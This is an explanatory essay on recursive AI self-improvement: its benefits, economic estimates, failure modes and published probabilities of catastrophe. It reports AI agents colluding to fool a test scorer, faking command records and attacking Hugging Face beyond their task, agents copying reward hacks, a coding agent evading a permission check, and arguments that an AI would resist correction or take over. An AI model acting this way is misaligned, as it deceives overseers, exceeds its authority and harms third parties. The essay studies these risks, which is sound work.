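A closed loop would mostly bring the same things sooner. How much sooner depends on *r* in the feedback model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

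Suppose that human-directed research would produce an AI system able to design a cure for Alzheimer's in 2045, and that a closed loop would produce one in 2035 (both dates are invented). The gain from the loop would then be ten extra years of having the cure, not the cure itself. That would matter enormously to everyone who developed the disease in those ten years, but it is a much smaller benefit than people claim when they compare a world with superintelligence to a world that never gets it.

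The loop would do more than save time in two situations. In the first, human-directed progress stalls before AI becomes good enough to solve some problem, and only a closed loop would solve it. In the second, a war or an engineered pandemic strikes before the slower path has produced any protection. Both are possible, but it is hard to say how likely they are.

### Slow steps after fast research

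Faster research brings benefits sooner, but the steps that follow it limit how much sooner. Suppose a treatment needs two years of research and eight years of clinical trials. If the research went ten times as fast, it would take 0.2 years, and patients would get the treatment after 8.2 years instead of 10. Even instant research would save only two years, while halving the length of the trials alone would save four.

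Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it: its staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and more ideas than the company can pursue. The limits are stricter outside the laboratory. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", and it can't bring an election forward or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Anthropic expects that these bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people, even if AI research moved as fast as compute allowed.

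The 8.2 years are for a single treatment, so the figure slightly understates the benefit. Faster research would also produce more candidates, and if hospitals could test ten at once, patients might get ten new treatments instead of one. If the candidates were better, hospitals would waste fewer trials on drugs that don't work. Anthropic also thinks AI could help run more productive trials. But every trial needs volunteers, doctors and money, and some side effects take years to appear.

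Amodei has suggested asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The economist Benjamin Jones opens a 2026 paper on AI with that passage. For some tasks, being smarter may not help much. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is close to a perfect sphere. He concedes that individual humans aren't at that point yet. The results in mathematics suggest that, in at least one field, there was a good deal of room to improve on the best humans.

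Mathematics also shows that a discovery may not bring practical benefits right away. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process sound and images, but the improvement is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it. He has no doubt that practical uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, but when he wrote, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, and she found the paper that solved it impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson notes that people could skip the slow step of understanding the ideas by letting AI models apply them too, but then they would have to trust work that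 they can't follow.

Microsoft plans to study its diagnostic system with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients would use the system, and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians. The company hasn't given a start date.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, which comes to 62 million a year. People who want to move fast often treat this as the price of a year's delay. It would be, if the technology were certain to work and would prevent every death. A fairer estimate multiplies it by two fractions:

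expected deaths per year of delay = 62 million × share of deaths prevented × chance that it works

The share should include only deaths that people wouldn't otherwise have prevented by then, and the chance should reflect the risk that the transition to advanced AI goes badly. The values in the table are invented.

| Share of deaths prevented | Chance that it works | Expected deaths per year of delay |
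|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62 million |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5 million |
| 20% | 50% | 6.2 million |
| 5% | 20% | 620,000 |

The top row is a hundred times the bottom one, so the headline figure of 62 million isn't very informative by itself. But even the bottom row amounts to about 1,700 people a day, and anyone who argues for delay should count that as a harm of waiting.

Delaying AI by a year can also delay a treatment by less than a year, because human researchers keep working in the meantime. In the example above, suppose the AI that makes research ten times as fast arrives a year late. By then people have done half of the two years of research. The AI finishes the rest in 0.1 years, and after the trials the treatment is ready at 9.1 years instead of 8.2, a delay of 0.9 years. However late the AI arrives, the treatment can't be delayed by more than 1.8 years, since people would have had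 it after ten years without AI. For a treatment that human researchers wouldn't find for a century, the possible loss is much greater. Delay therefore matters most if AI can do things like reversing aging, and those are also the gains with the least evidence behind them.

### Growth, and who would get it

Estimates of how much AI will raise economic growth differ enormously, partly because they assume different kinds of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.93% to 1.16% to US output in total over ten years, or up to 1.56% with an investment boom. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption could raise global output by 7% over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects an intelligence explosion, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by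 the end of the decade.

One survey's growth forecasts fall near the lower end of the range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

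The table converts these figures into extra output after ten years. For the two annual rates, it assumes that growth would otherwise be 2% and that the higher rate lasts the whole decade.

| Estimate | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (US) | about 1% |
| Survey median (US) | about 5% |
| Goldman Sachs (world) | 7% |
| Aschenbrenner | an economy about 11 times as large |

Only Aschenbrenner assumes anything like a closed loop. Acemoglu starts from the tasks that generative AI can take over and the costs it saves, so his figure isn't evidence about what automated research would do.

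Economists who model automated research disagree about whether it would make growth explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the debate. Aghion and colleagues find that automating the production of ideas could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold it back. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion from a model in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest tasks limit overall output. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, such tasks take up a growing share of the cost of research until they determine its pace. Davidson and colleagues, however, find that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The dispute is largely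 about whether AI would take over the remaining human tasks before those tasks hold back growth.

Slow growth wouldn't reassure everyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Growth is also a poor measure of some of the gains. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's would add little to a country's output, and might lower it by making years of paid care unnecessary.

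Growth figures also don't show who would benefit. If AI does work that people used to do for wages, the income goes first to whoever owns the models and chips, and everyone else depends on lower prices, taxes or shares in the companies. The economists in the survey gave a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. They thought it could greatly increase growth and wealth inequality, with many people leaving the labor force. They favored retraining, but expected it to raise the share of people in the labor force by only one percentage point in that scenario.

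Clune says that society must "completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit, but he doesn't say how. The estimate of lives saved also depends on how resources are allocated. Many people already die of treatable illnesses because they can't get treatment, and new discoveries won't help them unless someone pays for the clinics, staff and medicines.

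## What could go wrong?

The best-known worry about self-improving AI is that people will lose control of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the usual argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, just as King Midas failed to say what he really wanted when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever the system's goal, it will usually be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping that goal unchanged. The system may therefore resist if its developers notice a mistake and try to correct it, and it would probably succeed if it had improved itself far beyond human ability.

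This argument leaves out how a bad goal would get into a system that people had tested and found safe. One possibility with recursive self-improvement is that a small fault in one model passes to its successor and grows. Serious harm could also come from AI that does exactly what its owners want.

### Flaws that pass from model to model

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of improvement. In local improvement, as with Self-Refine, a system keeps nothing after the task ends. In lasting adaptation, it carries a change into later tasks, such as a stored memory, reusable code or new model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In recursive development, the system changes the procedure that produces, tests or approves future updates.

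Suppose a coding agent gets around a permission check to finish a job. The bad habit ends with the job unless the agent keeps a record of it. If the agent saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it, developers may later train a new model on those successful jobs, and the new model may learn the same shortcut. Gong and colleagues compare this to evolution, which works through variation, selection and inheritance. Developers can interrupt the process at any of these stages, for example by rejecting every update that evades permissions. But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that in recursive development, a revised improver may relax the standards for accepting updates, so developers have to recheck any guarantee they had for the old one.

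AI models have already inherited a harmless habit by accident. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward used to train a "nerdy" personality that users could select, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and some of the models' outputs went into later training data, which reinforced it. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause, and that model had the same habit. A tendency to hide mistakes would be much harder to find than the word "goblin", which anyone can search for in a model's answers.

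Some traits may even pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of them. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that data sometimes acquires the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as they would if a model retrained itself. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

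The most worrying laboratory result comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). The researchers took open models that refused harmful requests and added a harmless cue to the prompt, such as the word "Excellent". They trained each model to respond without the cue as it would have with it, then used the retrained model as the teacher for the next round. The training used only 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. On a separate test, the share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Their performance in mathematics held up, so a developer who monitored only their capabilities would have missed the change.

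These were the largest increases in the study, and the researchers picked the stage of training at which each model behaved worst. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. Harmless prompts that the team had selected for the purpose caused the problem, but random ones didn't. A model that no longer refuses requests also isn't necessarily pursuing goals of its own. Still, the process started from only safe answers and kind words, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

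### Fifty generations

A small risk of losing the intended goals in each generation compounds over many generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing them, independently of the others, and lost goals never come back, the chance of losing them within fifty generations is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Correcting flaws greatly reduces this risk. If testing and repair remove a share *c* of the flaws before the next generation, the risk at each step falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 − *c*).

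| Flaws caught and repaired | Chance that the goals survive fifty generations |
|---|---|
| none | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 99.9% | 0.9995 |

Three tests that each catch 90% of flaws would together catch 99.9% if they missed flaws independently. If the testers are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same flaws, which would leave the chance of survival at 0.95 and make the sequence riskier than it looks.

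Errors that generations share have the opposite effect in this calculation. Suppose all fifty generations rely on one alignment method that has a 1% chance of being unsound, and nothing else can go wrong. The first step still has a 1% chance of failing, but if it succeeds, all the others do too, so the goals survive with probability 0.99.

People might also repair a flaw some generations later. If each flawed generation has a 20% chance of being followed by a sound one, about 95% of generations will be sound in the long run. But the chance of at least one flawed generation in fifty is still 39%, and repair doesn't help if the flawed system has already done something irreversible, or happen at all if the system can prevent it. The 0.99 chance that a sound generation is followed by another sound one is invented too, and it would probably change from one generation to the next, since more capable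 models may be harder to test.

### Agents that cheat together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

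OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and many worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognized that this was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small trials. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

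The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and think it probably made others. Their agreement with OpenAI also ruled out investigating how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the main model involved, an internal research model, would have contributed to later models. The investigation therefore shows that AI agents can organize a serious attack that nobody asked for, but not that they were improving themselves or that a successor would inherit the tendency.

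Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but it was instructed not to tailor its code to the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

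Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

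Two of the experiments help show whether an AI system could pass a habit of cheating on to its successor. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared. The models' weights never changed, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A self-improving system could pass the habit on only if it lasted, and nobody has yet tested whether training a new model on the accepted cheats would make it last.

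### Development faster than review

A few days of agent activity produced more text than METR's investigators could read, and an automated laboratory would have the same problem every day. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, each frontier company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If a company's staff make 4,000 changes a day and its reviewers can check 2,000, they can check half. If AI raises output tenfold and review capacity stays the same, they can check one in twenty.

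AI can help review the code. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviews are useful. But they would have missed the other two-thirds, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the Claude that wrote the code.

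Human approval may also become a formality. Conitzer compares the people overseeing recursive self-improvement to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable successor is safe.

Speed makes this worse because faults take time to find and fix. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that safeguards that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern clearly in November and retired the nerdy personality in March. If a new generation of models had arrived every month, about four would have come out in between.

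### Could AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, it might also speed up the research that makes them safe. In the usual plan, developers start with a model they have confirmed is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. That model helps them align and test a slightly more capable successor, which then helps with the next one. If the steps are small enough, no model has to solve a problem far beyond its abilities.

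There is some evidence that AI can do part of the safety research. In Anthropic's April experiment, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem with a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends this evidence to ten known faults, comparing AI with 28 people who had each published a paper on the relevant fault. But automatic tests could measure all ten faults, and the study didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training. Doing without AI's help also has a serious weakness, because human safety researchers would have to keep up with automated research on everything else.

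Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if no model is scheming. Developers would rely on an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They can't get that estimate by giving a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signs inside the model, and judge how much it reveals. People can judge such evidence in systematically wrong ways, so a model trained to satisfy human reviewers may learn to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

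Combining the evidence is just as difficult. As a made-up example, suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as honest. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is honest become 2^10 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the chance is still 33%. A developer who wrongly treated the papers as independent could therefore greatly underestimate the risk, even if every paper reported its own results correctly. This mistake would be especially easy to make if copies of one model had written all ten.

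Human science has often been badly wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. Physics recovered because its mistakes could show up safely in later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI lacks this protection, since the first sign of an overoptimistic assessment might be the release of a dangerous model.

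One possible remedy is to train models on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody knows how to predict whether it will. Another is to break hard judgments into pieces that people can check, though existing methods have no good way to put related pieces of evidence back together. One way to make progress is to give non-experts problems that experts have already solved and see which methods help them reach the right answers.

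The argument is strongest for the late stages of the plan, when AI chooses the methods and writes the assessments. While people still do that work, AI can run their experiments without deciding whether the next model is safe. Conitzer's objection also concerns full automation. He argues that if people hand all alignment research to AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right without help from the research it is supposed to carry out. He thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

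In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) would rather build AI that is good at doing research with people, and improve the human researchers along with it. This avoids handing the research over to AI entirely for as long as people can contribute, but it doesn't stop another developer from leaving people out because they slow the work down.

### Control by a few

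Even perfectly aligned AI could be dangerous, because alignment means that AI pursues the goals its developers intend, and those goals could be bad for everyone else. Anthropic warns that the productivity gains it expects could also be used for authoritarian surveillance of whole populations, or for influence campaigns that tailor manipulation to each person. Today a government that wants to spy on everyone needs many people to help, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist, but with obedient AI workers it would no longer need those people.

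RSI could concentrate power further. If better AI helps a company build better AI, an early lead may grow, and the leader can keep its best models for its own use. Even some people who doubt that progress will explode expect only a few companies to stay at the front. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly.

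A permanent dictatorship of this kind would leave a few humans in control, but for everyone else it might be as hard to reverse as a loss of human control. Spreading the technology more widely would reduce this danger but increase the risk of biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI could make it easier for small groups, or even individuals, to create them. The more people have access to a very capable model, the more likely one of them will want to use it that way.

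### Instability between states

Governments may fear a rival's lead as much as the technology itself. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If research in both countries becomes ten times as fast, that six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. A government that expects to fall too far behind to catch up has a reason to sabotage or attack its rival's data centers while it still can, and the rival has a reason to prepare for that.

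Secrecy would make mistakes more likely. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so a government might overestimate a rival's progress or suspect a secret project that doesn't exist. Decisions that would normally take years of diplomacy might have to be made in months. There is little direct evidence about the danger of conflict, because no country has yet had a lead of this kind. If enough officials expect an intelligence explosion, that expectation could start a conflict even if the explosion never happens. Competition also pushes developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

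### Reasons for doubt

Many of these dangers depend on rapid progress, which may not happen. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the usual claim has three parts, all of which must be true: some quantity, such as the general intelligence of AI, will grow; its growth will accelerate; and the acceleration will cause a break in human history.

Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but rejects the claim that progress will accelerate, because he expects friction to use up much of the gain. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. One researcher can direct three or four at a time, and a few people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Like Salvaggio, he expects similar agents to repeat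 one another. And companies are unlikely to let AI alone decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Lambert wrote this in March 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. That finding doesn't refute him, because he expected a year or more of rapid progress, but his view will be harder to defend if the pace keeps rising. If he is right, people will have much more time to find inherited flaws and to argue about who should control AI. But a more harmful trait could still spread without an intelligence explosion, as the goblins did.

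In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to picturing AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they think that AI's effects depend more on how people deploy it than on what it can do in principle, and that organizations take time to use a technology effectively even when it becomes available to everyone at once. On this view, courts, regulators and companies would have time to learn from early accidents, as they have with other technologies.

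Other critics argue that talk of extinction draws money and political effort away from present harms such as misinformation, biased algorithms and violations of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of problem. Neglect of present harms would be a reason to divide attention better, but it would not change how likely a catastrophe is.

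The idea of AI as a normal technology is more convincing for harms that require wide use, such as job losses, than for harms that can begin inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most were running a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Ordinary institutions did respond. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, OpenAI deactivated the research model, and METR published its findings in August. But OpenAI's models had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out.

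## How likely is a catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of this gap is real disagreement about how AI will behave, but some arises because people are estimating different things. "Doom" can mean extinction, an AI takeover that leaves people alive, or some vaguer loss of power. Forecasters also consider different time periods and make different assumptions about what AI developers will do.

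The figures come from surveys, forecasting tournaments, individual judgment, and calculations that multiply the chances of several steps.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues run the best-known surveys, which go to people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at any point in the future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

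Other wordings in the survey produced medians of 5% to 10%. The 10% came from a question about people going extinct or losing power because they failed to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, yet the broader question produced a lower median. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the more specific scenario apparently struck people as more plausible.

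Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Because this question assumes human-level AI, someone who doubts that it will ever arrive could give a high answer here and a low one to the question about extinction.

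The estimate depends heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a slightly different version of the extinction question, and their median answer was about 50%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. AI researchers may be biased the other way because they have chosen to build AI, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. The researchers' answers are also getting old. Globaia's *How It Could Go* dates the newest survey round, with 1,580 researchers, to December 2024, long before METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

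### Forecasting tournaments

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-range events unusually well, to argue about the largest risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%. Individual answers across the tournament varied far more, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

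The institute tried to find out why in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and had them study and debate each other's arguments. Afterward, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so an AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have counted. Much of the disagreement was about this century. When the groups considered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a severe loss of well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

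In September 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in prediction contests, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. This is much higher than the superforecasters' figure, partly because a takeover is a broader event than extinction.

The format in which people answer can change their estimates more than arguments do. In another of the institute's surveys, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they were asked to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and few would think to write 0.000007%.

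Even specialists in forecasting can misreport what they have measured. The institute's expert panel, the subject of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), predicted that 23% of its members would later choose a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after critics pointed out the mistake.

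### Individual judgments

The best-known recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from November 16, he says the risk of an AI takeover within a year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He also gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence built in the next year would take over. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

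Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover in the next three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). Reaching 50% would take an average of about 21% a year, so the higher figure depends on companies not acting, on the risk growing, or on both.

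*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's P(doom) as 46%. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That year he also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, a distinction that is lost when a list gives only one number per person.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He also judged that current models pose little risk. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% has no deadline and covers any outcome in which "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

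One of the highest recent figures comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) imagine a panel of risk assessors who give a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, it takes a year and a half to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and regulation reduces the risk to about 40%. The paper gives these numbers only "for the sake of example", and a takeover would not necessarily mean extinction.

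*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland puts the chance of AI takeover at 75% if developers race at nearly full speed from 2029, and at 28% if countries agree on a verified slowdown. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Someone who accepted both and thought the race and the agreement equally likely would put the overall chance at about 52%. That figure doesn't help anyone choose between racing and slowing down, because it already includes a guess about which one people will choose. Comparing the expected value of the options requires a separate probability for each, which most published estimates don't provide.

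### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers split the problem into smaller questions and multiply the probabilities. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2021 a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that can plan and act strategically. He multiplied the chances of six steps that must all happen. Developers must be able to build such systems (65%) and have strong incentives to do so (80%). Aligned versions must be much harder to build than versions that only look attractive (40%). Some systems must then seek power in harmful ways (65%), go on to disempower nearly everyone (40%), and thereby cause an existential catastrophe (95%). Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would more than double the result, to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

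Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might be spared. They consider four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
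- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction requires all four to fail. If *s* is the chance that a story comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄)

Someone might give the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. For that person, the chance that AI becomes extremely powerful despite scientific barriers is 0.9, and the chance that no ban stops it either is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Alignment then fails half the time, which leaves 0.36, and oversight fails in 60% of those cases, which leaves a 0.216, or about 22%, chance of catastrophe. The table compares this person with four others whom Cappelen and colleagues describe.

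| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four stories is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Multiplying the four probabilities together makes the pessimist's estimate of destruction 6,561 times as high as the strong optimist's.

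Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance is at least about 5%, because each story faces serious difficulties. Recursive self-improvement is one of their reasons to doubt a technical plateau. A ban would require rival developers around the world to give up something each of them wants. Alignment is hard if people and AI compete for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a ban or a technical plateau will prevent extremely powerful AI would have to be 75% confident in alignment and oversight together to get the risk down to 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

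However, this result covers the next few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, though not AI merely gaining political control. So it can't be compared with Christiano's estimate for next year.

Multiplying probabilities can also produce estimates that are too low or too high. Carlsmith's method tends to give answers that are too low, because every added step reduces the result and the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a dictator who uses obedient AI. Using survival stories can give answers that are too high if the list is incomplete. If the alignment fan had overlooked a fifth story with a 30% chance of saving humanity when the others fail, the right figure would be 15% instead of 22%.

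A more subtle mistake is to forget that each chance assumes the earlier stories have failed. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to survive, and that each story has a 90% chance of coming true if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each story then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the four 50% chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25%. But the risk is 0.01% in the easy case and 65.6% in the hard one, which averages to about 33%. Because the first failure is strong evidence that survival is hard, the second story's chance should drop to 18%, and the next two should drop to 11% and 10% as each earlier story fails.

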